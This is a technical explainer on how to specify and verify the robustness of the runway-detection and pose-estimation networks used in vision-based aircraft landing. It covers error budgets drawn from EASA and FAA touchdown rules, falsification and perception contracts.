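# Robustness specifications for the keypoint, pose and bounding-box outputs of landing-guidance networks

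## How a landing-guidance network works and what a robustness specification contains

Vision-based landing uses an onboard camera to work out where an aircraft is relative to the runway during the approach. A neural network (a program whose internal numbers engineers fit to example images) finds the runway in each picture, and conventional software turns the result into a position and then into steering guidance. The established alternative, the Instrument Landing System (ILS), guides aircraft along radio beams and needs costly equipment at each airport. Satellite navigation needs less ground equipment but can be jammed or spoofed. A camera depends on neither system, so it can provide an independent check on both or a backup when they fail.

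Robustness here means that the output stays good when the image changes in ways that should not matter, such as a little sensor noise or a brighter sky. A robustness specification makes this exact by stating that for every input in a given set, the output stays in a given set. The standard specification for networks that sort images into classes does not fit landing networks, which output a box around the runway, the image coordinates of the runway's corners, or a pose, which is the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The right specification for these outputs depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses them.

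### One image through the processing chain

In this example, a level camera looks along the centreline of a flat runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long. The camera is 68 m up and 1,000 m before the threshold (the near end of the runway). *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presents a public set of runway images, puts the landing aiming point 300 m beyond the threshold. Measured to that point, the aircraft is on a path of 3.0 degrees, the arctangent of 68/1,300.

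In the simplest model of a camera, an object of width W at distance d appears f × W / d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. A realistic value for f is 3,000, since Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues calibrated the LARD camera at roughly 3,400 to 3,500 in *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*. The near edge of the runway, 45 m wide and 1,000 m away, is then 3,000 × 45 / 1,000 = 135 pixels wide, and the far edge, 4,000 m away, is only 34. By the same rule, the near edge is 204 pixels below the horizon and the far edge 51, so three kilometres of runway fill 153 rows of the image. The box around the runway covers less than 0.2% of a 12-megapixel image.

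A detector network first has to find that box. It usually outputs several candidates, each with a confidence score. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a chain in which each candidate also has its own corner coordinates, and a selection rule keeps the highest-scoring candidate above a threshold. This rule can make the coordinates jump suddenly. If two parallel runways score 0.81 and 0.80, a faint change in the image can reverse their order and move every coordinate to the other runway.

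In designs with a separate keypoint network, software then crops the image around the box, with some margin, and passes the crop to that network. A keypoint is an image point whose position on the real runway is known, such as a runway corner. For each keypoint, many networks produce a heatmap, which is a grid of scores whose peak marks the predicted position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) converts the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the grid positions, an operation called soft argmax. This gives positions to a fraction of a pixel from a coarse grid, but a heatmap with two separate peaks yields a point between them. For example, weights of 0.75 at column 10 and 0.25 at column 14 give column 11, where the network may have detected nothing.

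Perspective-n-Point (PnP) is the calculation that recovers the pose from the keypoints. Write ξᵢ for the position of keypoint i on the real runway, yᵢ for its predicted position in the image, and project(ξᵢ; p, R) for the place where that point would appear to a camera at position p with orientation R. PnP returns the p and R that minimise

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R)‖²

The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates. The pose has six unknowns, or three if another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude, as *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) points out. The extra coordinates allow a partial check, because a single misplaced corner usually produces a set of corners that no pose fits exactly. Errors that mimic the view from a slightly different pose go undetected and make the pose estimate wrong. Valentin and colleagues add that at low altitude the calculation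 becomes sensitive to small errors in the image positions. A common refinement gives less weight to the points the network is less certain about, and *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) applies it to the four runway corners.

A filter then combines the latest pose with earlier poses and a model of how aircraft move, which smooths out frame-to-frame noise. Guidance software converts the filtered pose into deviations from the desired path, and the pilot or autopilot corrects them.

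### The system Daedalean described in 2021

One of the few complete systems with a detailed public description comes from Daedalean, a Zürich company that studied it jointly with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system processes images. A 12.3-megapixel camera delivers six frames per second, and a detector network and a tracker locate the runway and follow it from frame to frame. Software then enlarges the bounding box around the runway to three times its size and resizes the contents to 128 × 128 pixels. If each side triples, the box of the illustrative runway grows to 405 × 459 pixels, and one pixel of the resized crop covers about 3.2 columns and 3.6 rows of the camera image. A specification that gives a tolerance in pixels therefore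 needs to state which image those pixels belong to.

From here the design departs from the usual chain. The network that reads the crop outputs six numbers describing the runway's geometry: two coordinates for the vanishing point (where the runway's sides would meet if extended), three angles, and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold. A closed-form formula converts these into a pose without PnP. Balduzzi and colleagues objected to relying on corners alone for two reasons. Trees or weather can hide corners, and the near ones leave the view once the aircraft passes the threshold. Small corner errors can also cause large pose errors, since the camera's altitude depends on the angle between the runway's sides. Seen from the centreline, half the runway's width divided by the altitude equals the tangent of half that angle. For the illustrative runway, moving both far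 corners outward by one pixel raises the altitude calculated from the angle alone from 68 m to 69.4 m.

The formula also needs the runway's true width, which comes from a database, because a narrow runway nearby and a wide one further off can look identical. During one test approach the recorded width was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated both distance and altitude while the glide angle stayed within 0.3 degrees. On the illustrative runway, a recorded width of 44 m instead of 45 m would reduce the estimated distance to 978 m and the altitude to 66.5 m. Checking properties of the network alone would not reveal this error, since the network's output was right.

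Four copies of the network with different random starting values each give an estimate and an uncertainty. A Kalman filter, which merges noisy measurements with a motion model, produces the final pose and the deviations from the glide path. Daedalean intended the system for daylight, distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the threshold, and lateral deviations below 5 degrees.

FAA staff observed two test flights in Florida in March 2021. Guidance was good on most approaches, including some to runways absent from the training data. The instructive failures came from the detector. On two approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the correct one. Its uncertainty was high and it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges. The geometry network's definition of valid input excluded crops without a runway, so even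 a perfect guarantee for that network would not have covered the river.

### Where vision-based landing stands in 2026

Airlines do not yet use this technology. Airbus (2026) describes its Vision Landing Application as research and far from commercial certification, eight years after it began its first project on landing by image recognition. In an interview with Wormald for *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*, Airbus's autonomy lead, Matthieu Gallas, blamed the slow pace on certification and the time the technology takes to mature, rather than on public opinion. Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January.

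Researchers also still disagree about relying on corners. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) proposes predicting runway lines because corner-only pose calculations can fail when corners fall outside the image late in the approach. Most public research still uses corners, partly because the public data include corner labels.

Most of those data come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). The first version has 14,433 training images, all rendered from Google Earth, and 2,315 test images, of which 103 come from real landing videos. Each label consists of the pixel coordinates of the four runway corners. Ducoffe and colleagues restricted the main task to clear daylight and a fully visible runway, seen from inside an approach cone that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the aiming point. The illustrative aircraft is inside that cone. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledged that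 pose is sensitive to corner errors and left the problem outside the dataset's scope.

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to around 110,000 images from five image generators and added airports with several runways. They had to re-survey the runway corners for each generator because the public runway database they started from was typically off by a few metres. A sideways error of one metre at the threshold is three pixels in the illustrative image, which is more than the average error of a good network.

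### Why "the label must not change" does not carry over

For a classifier, write f_c(x) for the score that the network gives to class c on image x, and X for the set of images to cover. If c is the true class, the standard robustness property is

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every x in X and every other class j.

A classifier is robust if the true class keeps the highest score on every input in the set. This property needs no tolerance, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and its scores can change considerably without changing the answer.

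A specification for coordinates cannot require the output to stay the same, because almost any change in the image moves a predicted corner by some fraction of a pixel, and every useful network would fail. The predicted corners are also inexact before the image is changed. On validation images from LARD, the networks that Valentin and colleagues built with soft argmax had mean corner errors between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels, and the same networks with a more conventional output layer had errors from 1.46 to more than 10 pixels. Rounding coordinates to bins and treating each bin as a class would not work well either, because a corner near the border of two bins could change class after moving a hundredth of a pixel, while a corner in the middle of a bin could drift half a bin without violating the specification.

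A limit on the size of each corner's error also ignores the error's direction, which can matter more than its size. Suppose each near corner of the illustrative runway is one pixel off. If both corners move to the right, the near edge stays 135 pixels wide, and the effect resembles a sideways shift of about 0.3 m. If they move apart, the edge becomes 137 pixels wide, and the distance calculated from its width falls from 1,000 m to 985 m.

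The harm also depends on the aircraft's distance from the runway. An edge that appears one pixel too wide shortens the estimated distance by 7 m at 1,000 m from the threshold and by 65 m at 3,000 m. The larger error is not necessarily worse, because an aircraft 3,000 m out has time to correct it. The pose error that is tolerable at each distance cannot be determined from the image alone and has to come from an error budget, which divides a permitted total error among its causes.

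### The four parts of a specification

A specification for such outputs needs an input set, a reference output, an output tolerance and a stated strength. Here is an invented one for the illustrative runway: for every image that differs from the given one by at most 0.002 at any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each of the eight corner coordinates lies within 2 pixels of its true value, and this is proved. In symbols, with f for the network, r for the reference output and T for the tolerance,

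f(x) − r(x) lies in T for every x in X.

The input set in this example is tiny. A change of 0.002 is about half of one grey level out of 255, and the set doesn't include images taken in fog or at a different airport. Larger sets, such as every view of a runway from inside an approach cone, are closer to what a certifier would want but much harder to describe mathematically.

The error is measured from a reference output, which is either the true value or the network's own output on the unperturbed image. Suppose the network places a corner 1.5 pixels too far right on the unperturbed image, and noise moves it another pixel to the right. The error is 1 pixel relative to the network's unperturbed output, so the example specification holds, but 2.5 pixels relative to the true position, so the specification fails.

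The output tolerance is the set of errors that the specification permits. It can be a limit per coordinate, as here, or a region that allows some combinations of errors and excludes others. For boxes the customary measure is Intersection over Union (IoU), the area that two boxes A and B share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / (area(A) + area(B) − area(A ∩ B))

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. In an example from *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), boxes of area 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/14. Moving the illustrative runway's box 10 pixels left or right gives an IoU of 125/145, or 0.86. IoU therefore measures how far apart two boxes are but not the direction, which the later stages may need.

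A robustness claim can be proved, statistical or tested. A proof covers every image in the specified set. A statistical claim bounds how often failures occur, under assumptions about how the images arise. If a network passed on all 2,315 LARD test images, and if these were independent draws from real operations, one could say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.13% of such images. The LARD images don't meet that assumption, because nearly all are synthetic and there are about 28 views of each runway. Passing on all of them would therefore be a test result, which covers only the images tested.

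Cohen and colleagues published a specification with all four parts. The input set consists of the versions of one LARD image produced by a bounded amount of noise, brightness change or contrast change. The reference is the true box, and the tolerance requires the network's top-scoring box to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. The claim is a proof, which they obtain by propagating intervals through the network and then through the IoU formula.

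### Sound and complete proofs on a two-number network

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce on the input set, or a larger set that contains them. Verifiers, the programs that attempt proofs, mostly work by computing such a set and checking that it lies within the tolerance.

Suppose a toy network takes two numbers, a and b. It computes u = a + b and v = a − b, replaces either with zero if it is negative (a step called ReLU), and outputs the coordinate y = u − v. The input a ranges from 4 to 6, and b ranges from 1 to 3. The reference output is 4, the value at the midpoint, where a = 5 and b = 2. Both u and v stay positive over these ranges, so y = 2b. The actual outputs therefore range from 2 to 6, and the largest error is 2.

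A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity does not account for this. It computes that u lies between 5 and 9 and v between 1 and 5, so it bounds y between 5 − 5 = 0 and 9 − 1 = 8. These bounds are correct but loose, because u and v both depend on a and so cannot take those extreme values together.

With a tolerance of ±4, the verifier proves the property. With ±1, the property is false because b = 3 gives an error of 2, and the verifier correctly does not prove it. With ±3, the property is true, but the verifier still fails to prove it. This verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. It is not complete, since a complete verifier would prove every true property given enough time. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, the network may violate the property or the bounds may be too loose.

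More computation can close the gap. Splitting the range of a into 4 to 5 and 5 to 6 and repeating the calculation on each half puts y between 1 and 7 both times, which proves the ±3 property. Complete verifiers split more systematically, often by whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. The small runway detector that Cohen and colleagues verified takes images of only 256 × 256 pixels, but its first layer alone has more than half a million ReLUs. They used a sound but incomplete method.

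## Setting the permitted pose error from landing requirements

Guidance software steers the aircraft according to its estimated deviation from the approach path. A pose error that changes this estimate affects steering immediately, while a much larger error in another direction can be harmless. A pose tolerance therefore needs a separate limit for each direction that matters.

### Ways to measure a pose error

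The position error is the estimated position minus the true position, in axes fixed to the runway. Its components are e_along (positive towards the runway), e_cross (positive to the right) and e_vert (positive upwards). The norm, √(e_along² + e_cross² + e_vert²), summarises them as a single number in metres.

The norm measures the size of the error but not its direction, so two errors with the same 10 m norm can affect the autopilot differently. The illustrative aircraft is on a path of 2.99 degrees to its aiming point. If the camera places it 10 m too close to the runway, the calculated angle becomes 3.02 degrees, and the autopilot barely reacts. If the camera places it 10 m too high, the angle becomes 3.43 degrees, and the autopilot descends to correct an error that does not exist.

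For a path of angle γ, the error that reaches vertical guidance is

e_glide = e_vert + e_along × tan γ

On a 3-degree path, tan γ is about 0.052, so a metre of height error counts as much as 19 m of distance error. Height and distance errors can also cancel. When the recorded runway width is a metre too small, as in the earlier example, the norm of the error is 22 m, but e_glide is only about −0.35 m because the aircraft appears both too low and too close.

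A vertical tolerance can reasonably be tighter for overestimates of height than for underestimates. A camera that overestimates height makes the aircraft fly too low and land short. A constant overestimate of 12.6 m moves the point where the path meets the runway from 300 m beyond the threshold to 60 m, the earliest touchdown that regulators accept. A constant underestimate of the same size moves it to 540 m, well before the far limit of 823 m.

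Guidance systems treat lateral and vertical deviation separately and usually express each as an angle. Balduzzi and colleagues measured lateral deviation from a point on the centreline 2 km beyond the threshold, and vertical deviation from a point on the glide path 1 km beyond it. Angles suit a camera because an error of scale, such as a wrong runway width, does not change them, but a fixed angle corresponds to fewer metres as the aircraft gets closer. In the Daedalean system, 0.3 degrees of lateral deviation is 30 m at 2 nautical miles from the threshold and 13 m at 0.3 nautical miles. Touchdown requirements are in metres, so a tolerance in degrees has to be converted at each distance.

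Rotation error can likewise be split into roll, pitch and heading (Euler angles) or expressed as the single angle through which the estimated orientation must turn to match the true one. This angle is arccos((trace(R̂Rᵀ) − 1)/2), where R̂ is the estimated rotation matrix and R the true one. It does not depend on a convention for the order of the three rotations, but that order hardly matters at the small attitudes of a normal approach. The single angle also merges errors with different effects. At 60 m/s, an autopilot that aligns the aircraft with a heading half a degree wrong lets it drift sideways by about half a metre every second, while half a degree of roll error has no comparable effect on the ground. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical camera system that keeps an aircraft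 on the centreline after touchdown, in which the network outputs lateral distance and heading as separate values.

### What the landing rules limit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA both limit where an aircraft may touch down in an automatic landing. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the aircraft should touch down between 60 m and 823 m beyond the threshold, with its outer landing gear no more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway. The acceptable probability of breaking each limit is one in a million when wind, weight, equipment tolerances and the other variables follow their expected distributions. With one variable held at its most adverse value, the acceptable probability rises to one in 100,000, and the 823 m limit increases to 914 m. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach,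 Landing* has the same one-in-a-million limits for touchdown position. Both agencies also limit structural load and bank angle.

These figures describe where the wheels meet the runway, so they apply whatever sensor guides the aircraft. But they cover the whole landing system, which in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) includes all the sensors, computers and actuators needed to control the aircraft to touchdown. Camera error can therefore account for only part of the 21 m. The methods for showing compliance also assume radio or satellite guidance. Under the FAA's rules, an applicant may establish the flight path with a vision system after showing that this is feasible, but the FAA gives no accuracy model for a camera.

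The FAA also limits how far the aircraft may stray from its path before touchdown. It gives these limits in microamps, the unit of the current that drives a cockpit deviation needle. From 300 feet down to touchdown, the lateral deviation should stay within 25 microamps 95% of the time. From 300 feet to the start of the flare (the final levelling-off), the vertical deviation should stay within 35 microamps or 12 feet, whichever is greater. Both limits are relative to the indicated path, so an aircraft that perfectly followed a camera estimate 10 m off to one side would meet them. They therefore cannot serve as limits on vision error.

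The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for guidance signals in *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018), which covers both ILS and satellite navigation. For ILS in Category III, the class for the lowest visibility, the commonly quoted limit is that the beam's course line must lie within 3 m of the centreline at the threshold. For satellite navigation, an alert limit is the largest pose error that may go unannounced in a given operation. The usual alert limits for satellite approaches in Category I, the least demanding precision class, are 40 m horizontally and between 10 and 35 m vertically.

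Copying the satellite figures for a camera would be a mistake, even though they already have the form of a permitted position error. In the Philippine aviation authority's version of the ICAO rules, CAAP (2020), the requirements apply to the satellite signal combined with a receiver that is assumed to be free of faults. In a vision system the network does the receiver's job, and a robustness specification has to cover the network's faults.

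| Figure | What it limits | Use for a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown 60–823 m from the threshold, outer gear within 21 m of the centreline; probability 10⁻⁶ for each limit | The whole aircraft and landing system | Carries over as the total to divide |
| The same limits with the far one at 914 m; probability 10⁻⁵ with one variable at its worst | The whole aircraft and landing system | Carries over, and suits a worst-case vision error |
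| 25 microamps laterally; 35 microamps or 12 feet vertically; 95% of the time below 300 feet | Deviation from the indicated path | Limits only the control share |
| 3 m at the threshold, Category III ILS | Alignment of the radio beam | Comparison only |
| 40 m horizontally, 10–35 m vertically, Category I satellite approach | Position error from the signal, with a fault-free receiver | Needs a new budget |

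### Dividing the limit among its causes

Aviation engineers divide the total error of an aircraft's position into three parts:

total error = path definition error + navigation error + flight technical error

Path definition error is the difference between the intended path and the one stored in the computer. It arises, for instance, when a survey misplaces the threshold. LARD 2.0 had to correct a database whose runway corners were off by a few metres, and an offset that large could use up an entire error budget. Navigation error is the difference between the estimated and true positions, and for a vision system it includes the pose error. Flight technical error is the deviation that the pilot or autopilot fails to remove.

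Navigation error translates almost directly into landing position error. If the camera-based estimate is 2 m left of the aircraft's true position, the autopilot steers right until the estimate is on the centreline, which leaves the aircraft 2 m to the right of it. According to the *Guide sur la mise en application des normes et pratiques recommandées* from ANAC, Côte d'Ivoire's aviation authority, the designers of the satellite standards started from requirements on the total system, which covers the signal, the airborne equipment and the aircraft's ability to follow the path, and deduced the signal's share of the error budget from these.

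This worked example uses a lateral limit of 8 m, taken from the Civil Aviation Authority of Kosovo's *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016). Crews use the form to mark where an automatic landing touched down relative to a zone about 300 to 750 m down the runway and within about 8 m of the centreline. The zone resembles an old American criterion. FAA (1971) guidance limited the lengthwise spread of touchdowns to 1,500 feet (457 m) on a two-sigma basis, which covers about 95% of landings if touchdowns are normally distributed. American guidance of that period also set a lateral limit of 27 feet (8.2 m) to either side. The 8 m figure should therefore probably be read as a 95% limit.

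Meeting the 8.2 m limit would not be enough for the modern rules. If the outermost wheels are 4.5 m from the aircraft's centreline, that centreline may be at most 16.8 m from the runway's. If 8.2 m is two standard deviations and the errors are normally distributed, about 40 landings in a million exceed 16.8 m, where the rules accept one, so a limit in metres means little without a probability of exceeding it.

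Now suppose, as invented but plausible figures, that control uses 5 m of the 8 m, and camera calibration and runway survey together use 1 m. If the errors add, vision gets

8 − 5 − 1 = 2 m

If they are independent, engineers usually combine them as a root sum of squares, and vision gets

√(8² − 5² − 1²) = √38 ≈ 6.2 m

The second answer is three times the first only because it rests on a different assumption about how the errors behave together. Root-sum-square combination is sound when the errors are independent, centre on zero and are stated at the same probability level. Gusts and random sensor noise nearly meet these conditions, because a large gust to the left rarely coincides with a large sensor error to the left.

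### Adding worst-case errors in full

A proved bound on vision error does not fit those conditions, because it gives no information about how often the error reaches the edge of the tolerance, or on which side. An attacker could choose an image change that holds the estimate as far left as possible, and a shadow along one edge of the runway could have the same effect.

Suppose the designer allows 6.2 m and the vision error stays at 6.2 m to the left for the whole approach. The other errors combine to √(5² + 1²) = 5.1 m at the 95% level, a standard deviation of 2.6 m. About 24% of landings then fall outside the 8 m limit, instead of the intended 5%. A better rule combines the random errors as a root sum of squares and adds the worst-case error in full:

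8 − √(5² + 1²) ≈ 2.9 m

Even a vision tolerance of 2.9 m may be too large, because a survey error at one runway is the same on every landing there. Allowing the full 1 m for this error brings the tolerance back down to 2 m.

The tolerance also depends on which requirement is used to set it. With one variable at its worst value, EASA permits an exceedance probability of 10⁻⁵, which for a normal distribution lies 4.26 standard deviations out on one side. With the same 2.6 m standard deviation, the constant vision error could be as large as 16.8 − 4.26 × 2.6 = 5.7 m. This figure assumes that the normal distribution still holds four standard deviations out, where flight tests supply almost no data. A designer who doubts this has good reason to keep the tighter figure.

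The FAA already treats faults in satellite guidance this way. It accepts a model in which a fault causes a constant bias throughout the approach and landing, since that is the worst case. Applicants may account for the probability that a monitor detects the fault, but they may not argue that the fault is rare.

Ordinary vision errors also persist, though for seconds rather than minutes. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors stayed correlated for 2.7 to 3.5 seconds on average, or roughly 16 to 21 frames at the system's six frames per second. A filter that treats the errors in each frame as independent will therefore be overconfident. Their own simulation of the filter drew independent errors for each frame, and they noted that a complete analysis would have to account for the correlation.

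### How the limit changes towards decision height

The 2 to 2.9 m applies near touchdown, where little time remains to correct an error. The FAA's tracking limits are looser further out. Converting them into metres under common ILS settings, this example assumes that 150 microamps of lateral deviation corresponds to 105 m at the threshold and that the antenna is 300 m beyond the far end of the illustrative runway. At 3,000 m before the threshold, where the looser limits for greater heights apply (50 microamps laterally and 75 vertically), the aircraft may be 67 m to the side of the indicated path and 21 m above or below it. At 1,000 m, the limits are 23 m laterally and 3.8 m vertically. The vertical allowance shrinks much faster, partly because the vertical angle is measured from a point near the touchdown zone, while the lateral angle is measured from beyond the far end of the runway.

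A vision tolerance can widen with distance in the same way, with limits such as |e_cross| ≤ c(d) and −a(d) ≤ e_glide ≤ b(d), where d is the distance to the threshold. How fast a, b and c may grow depends on how quickly the control loop removes an error, and determining this requires a closed-loop analysis.

Decision height is the height at which the pilot must abandon the approach unless they can see enough of the runway environment to continue. For a standard Category I approach it is 200 feet, or 61 m. The illustrative aircraft, at 68 m, would reach it in about two seconds at 70 m/s. If the pilot lands by eye from there, the vision system only has to deliver the aircraft to a position from which a normal landing is possible, and the touchdown budget no longer limits the camera's error. In an automatic landing, the camera's error still matters down to the runway, and after touchdown if the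 camera also guides the rollout. Many systems take height from a radio altimeter during the flare, which removes most of the camera's vertical error from the last seconds but none of its lateral error.

The same reasoning applies to alert limits. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* compares the protection level for each pose component, which is the error bound the system computes in flight, with that component's alert limit. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the system declares itself unavailable. Above decision height, the crew can respond to this warning with an unhurried go-around. Close to the ground there is less time, so the warning has to come at a smaller error or sooner. In the worked budget, 2.9 m is a candidate for the lateral alert limit at touchdown, because the calculation assumed that the error persists unnoticed.

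How often guidance may be wrong without warning depends on whether a pilot or an independent system would catch the error. Balduzzi and colleagues classed such an error as a major failure when a pilot flies in daylight with the runway in view, since the pilot would notice and correct the path. They classed it as catastrophic for a fully autonomous aircraft without an independent cross-check.

### The accuracy measured in Daedalean's flight tests

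On the first test approach in Florida, a 4-degree descent to a runway in the training data, the system's output stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. Using the system's own reference points, 0.3 degrees is 15.7 m sideways and 10.5 m vertically at 1,000 m before the threshold, and 13.4 m and 8.1 m at 0.3 nautical miles, where the intended operating range ended. The sideways distances are several times the 2 to 2.9 m lateral tolerance of the worked budget. But 0.3 degrees is only an upper limit on the disagreement with GPS, so the actual errors may have been much smaller.

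The flight data are not accurate enough to show how much smaller, because Balduzzi and colleagues had no better reference than GPS, to which they assigned an uncertainty of 10 m. At 1,000 m before the threshold, 10 m of height is 0.29 degrees, nearly the full width of the corridor on one side. They later corrected the GPS track using the altitude measured at touchdown, which removes a constant height offset but does not reduce the lateral uncertainty.

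The system kept giving guidance down to the runway during the demonstration, but the published evaluation excludes distances under 0.3 nautical miles. On a 3-degree path to the illustrative aiming point, an aircraft at that distance is still about 45 m high. The evaluation therefore contains no vision error measurements for the part of the flight where the touchdown limits bind. Checking a 2 m tolerance there would require a position reference accurate to a few tens of centimetres, which survey-grade satellite receivers can supply.

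## Finding the pose error that the control loop can absorb

Earlier in the approach, the lateral tolerance can be wider than the touchdown budget of 2 to 2.9 m. How much wider depends on the control loop, in which the autopilot steers using the camera's estimate and the next image shows the result.

Engineers can find how much pose error a control loop absorbs by searching for an error that makes the landing fail, by proving that no error within certain bounds does so, or by simulating many landings and working out how often each level of error leads to failure.

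### Searching for an error that breaks the landing

Falsification is an automated search for a case where a system breaks its requirements. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft, landing at Ann Arbor airport (KARB). The aircraft's vision system finds the runway with a detector network, locates its corners by matching the image against stored reference views, and computes the pose with PnP.

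They first defined an acceptable approach. Five conditions must hold until the aircraft has descended to 5 m, where the flare begins:

- Forward speed stays between 2.6 m/s below and 5.1 m/s above 1.3 times the stall speed.
- Sideways speed is at most 1.51 m/s.
- The aircraft never climbs, and never descends more than twice as fast as a 3-degree path requires.
- Seen from a point 3,048 m beyond the threshold, the aircraft stays within 2 degrees of the centreline.
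- Height stays between a 2.3-degree line that meets the ground at the threshold and a 3.7-degree line that meets it 610 m further on.

In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, the requirement is

(Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ ∧ Φ₃ ∧ Φ₄ ∧ Φ₅) U (h ≤ 5 m)

where Φ₁ to Φ₅ are the five conditions, ∧ means "and", U means "until" and h is the height.

Next they took the camera out of the loop and gave the controller the true state from the simulator. A search tool called Breach then added bounded noise to one quantity at a time over the last 800 m, with no wind. If five attempts produced no failure, they raised the bound and tried again. (Shrinking a large bound until the failures stop gives the same kind of answer.) Finally they compared the largest bound that produced no failure with the vision system's error.

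| Quantity | Largest bound with no failure found | Mean absolute vision error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 15% of the distance | 4.4 m (6.2 m) |
| Lateral position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m (0.42 m) |
| Height | 16% of the height | 0.69 m (1.07 m) |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.06° (0.09°) |
| Roll | 2° | 0.07° (0.02°) |
| Heading | 2.5° | 0.04° (0.06°) |

On average the vision errors are well inside the bounds, and when Shoouri and colleagues put the vision system back in the loop, the approach from the glide path met all five conditions. However, the bound on height error is 16 per cent of the height, so it falls from 7.7 m at the start of the tested segment to 0.8 m at the flare. The height error has a mean of 0.69 m and a standard deviation of 1.07 m, so it will often exceed 0.8 m unless it shrinks on the way down, and figures averaged over the whole approach don't show whether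 it does. Shoouri and colleagues also tried using a barometer for height, which cut the mean height error to 0.03 m.

The lateral bound has a different weakness, because a tolerance obtained by falsification depends on how strictly failure is defined. The condition on lateral position is very loose. It allows the aircraft to be 106 m from the centreline at the threshold, so the condition on sideways speed failed first. A constant lateral error of 6.5 m would make the aircraft fly 6.5 m to one side, possibly without breaking any of the five conditions, but the worked touchdown budget allows less than half that offset.

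Testing one quantity at a time also misses combinations of errors. At 800 m from the threshold, the bounds allow a distance error of 120 m, equivalent to 6.3 m of height on a 3-degree path, and a height error of 7.7 m. If the pose estimate places the aircraft too close and too high by these amounts, vertical guidance is wrong by 14 m, a case the search did not cover. PnP computes distance and height from the same corners, so misplaced corners can easily cause both errors at once.

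The small number of attempts also limits what the search can show. If Breach had drawn its noise at random, five attempts without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 45% of such noise patterns cause one. A directed search should do better than random draws, but nobody can say by how much. Finding no failure is therefore weak evidence of safety, although any failure the search does find is a definite fault, at least in the simulator.

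Shoouri and colleagues also started approaches off the path, on a grid of offsets up to 10 m. The controller recovered from lateral offsets between −6 and 7 m when given true positions, but only from offsets between −4 and 6 m with the camera in the loop, so vision error had reduced the margin for other disturbances. In some failed runs, the aircraft swung so hard that the runway left the image and the vision system gave no sensible output, a failure that a bound on noise does not represent.

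### Proving safety with a perception contract

A perception contract is a state-dependent bound on perception error under which the closed loop is shown to be safe. For each true state x of the aircraft, the contract allows a set of estimates M(x). It must meet two conditions. Conformance means the real vision system's estimate lies in M(x) for every state and environment covered. Correctness means the aircraft stays inside its required corridor whatever estimates from M(x) the controller receives. If both hold, the real system is safe.

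The illustrative runway shows how such a proof works. Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 m before the threshold at 70 m/s and within 10 m of the centreline, and that every second the autopilot removes 20% of the lateral offset it believes it has. If the true offset is at most b and the camera error at most c, then one second later the offset is at most

0.8 b + 0.2 c

Suppose the contract allows an error of 1 m plus 0.4% of the distance, which is 5 m at the start and 1 m at the threshold. Repeating the calculation over 14 seconds of flight, until the aircraft is 20 m from the threshold, gives a largest possible offset of 2.6 m. If the corridor there extends 3 m to either side, the proof succeeds. The offset can exceed the 1.1 m camera error allowed at that point because larger errors from several seconds earlier still affect the aircraft's position. If the contract allowed 5 m at every distance,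 the offset could reach 5.2 m and the proof would fail.

If glare doubles the camera's errors, the largest offset becomes 4.8 m and the proof fails again. Splitting the set of starting positions and treating each part separately would help little here, because the starting offset contributes only 0.44 m of the total. Excluding glare from the approved conditions restores the proof.

### The AutoLand case

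In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated this cycle of proof and repair. Their test case, AutoLand, is a simulated aircraft that flies a 3-degree path at 10 m/s from 2.3 km out. A network finds keypoints on the runway, and PnP computes the pose from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes around the path that shrink towards touchdown. The ambient brightness can vary from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

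The algorithm samples states and lighting conditions, runs the vision system on each, and records the estimates. It fits a curve through the estimates as the centre of M(x), then sets a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. From this contract it computes every state the aircraft could reach. If these states all stay in the boxes, the contract is correct. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If some lie inside and some outside, it splits the starting set, drops the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and fits a new contract.

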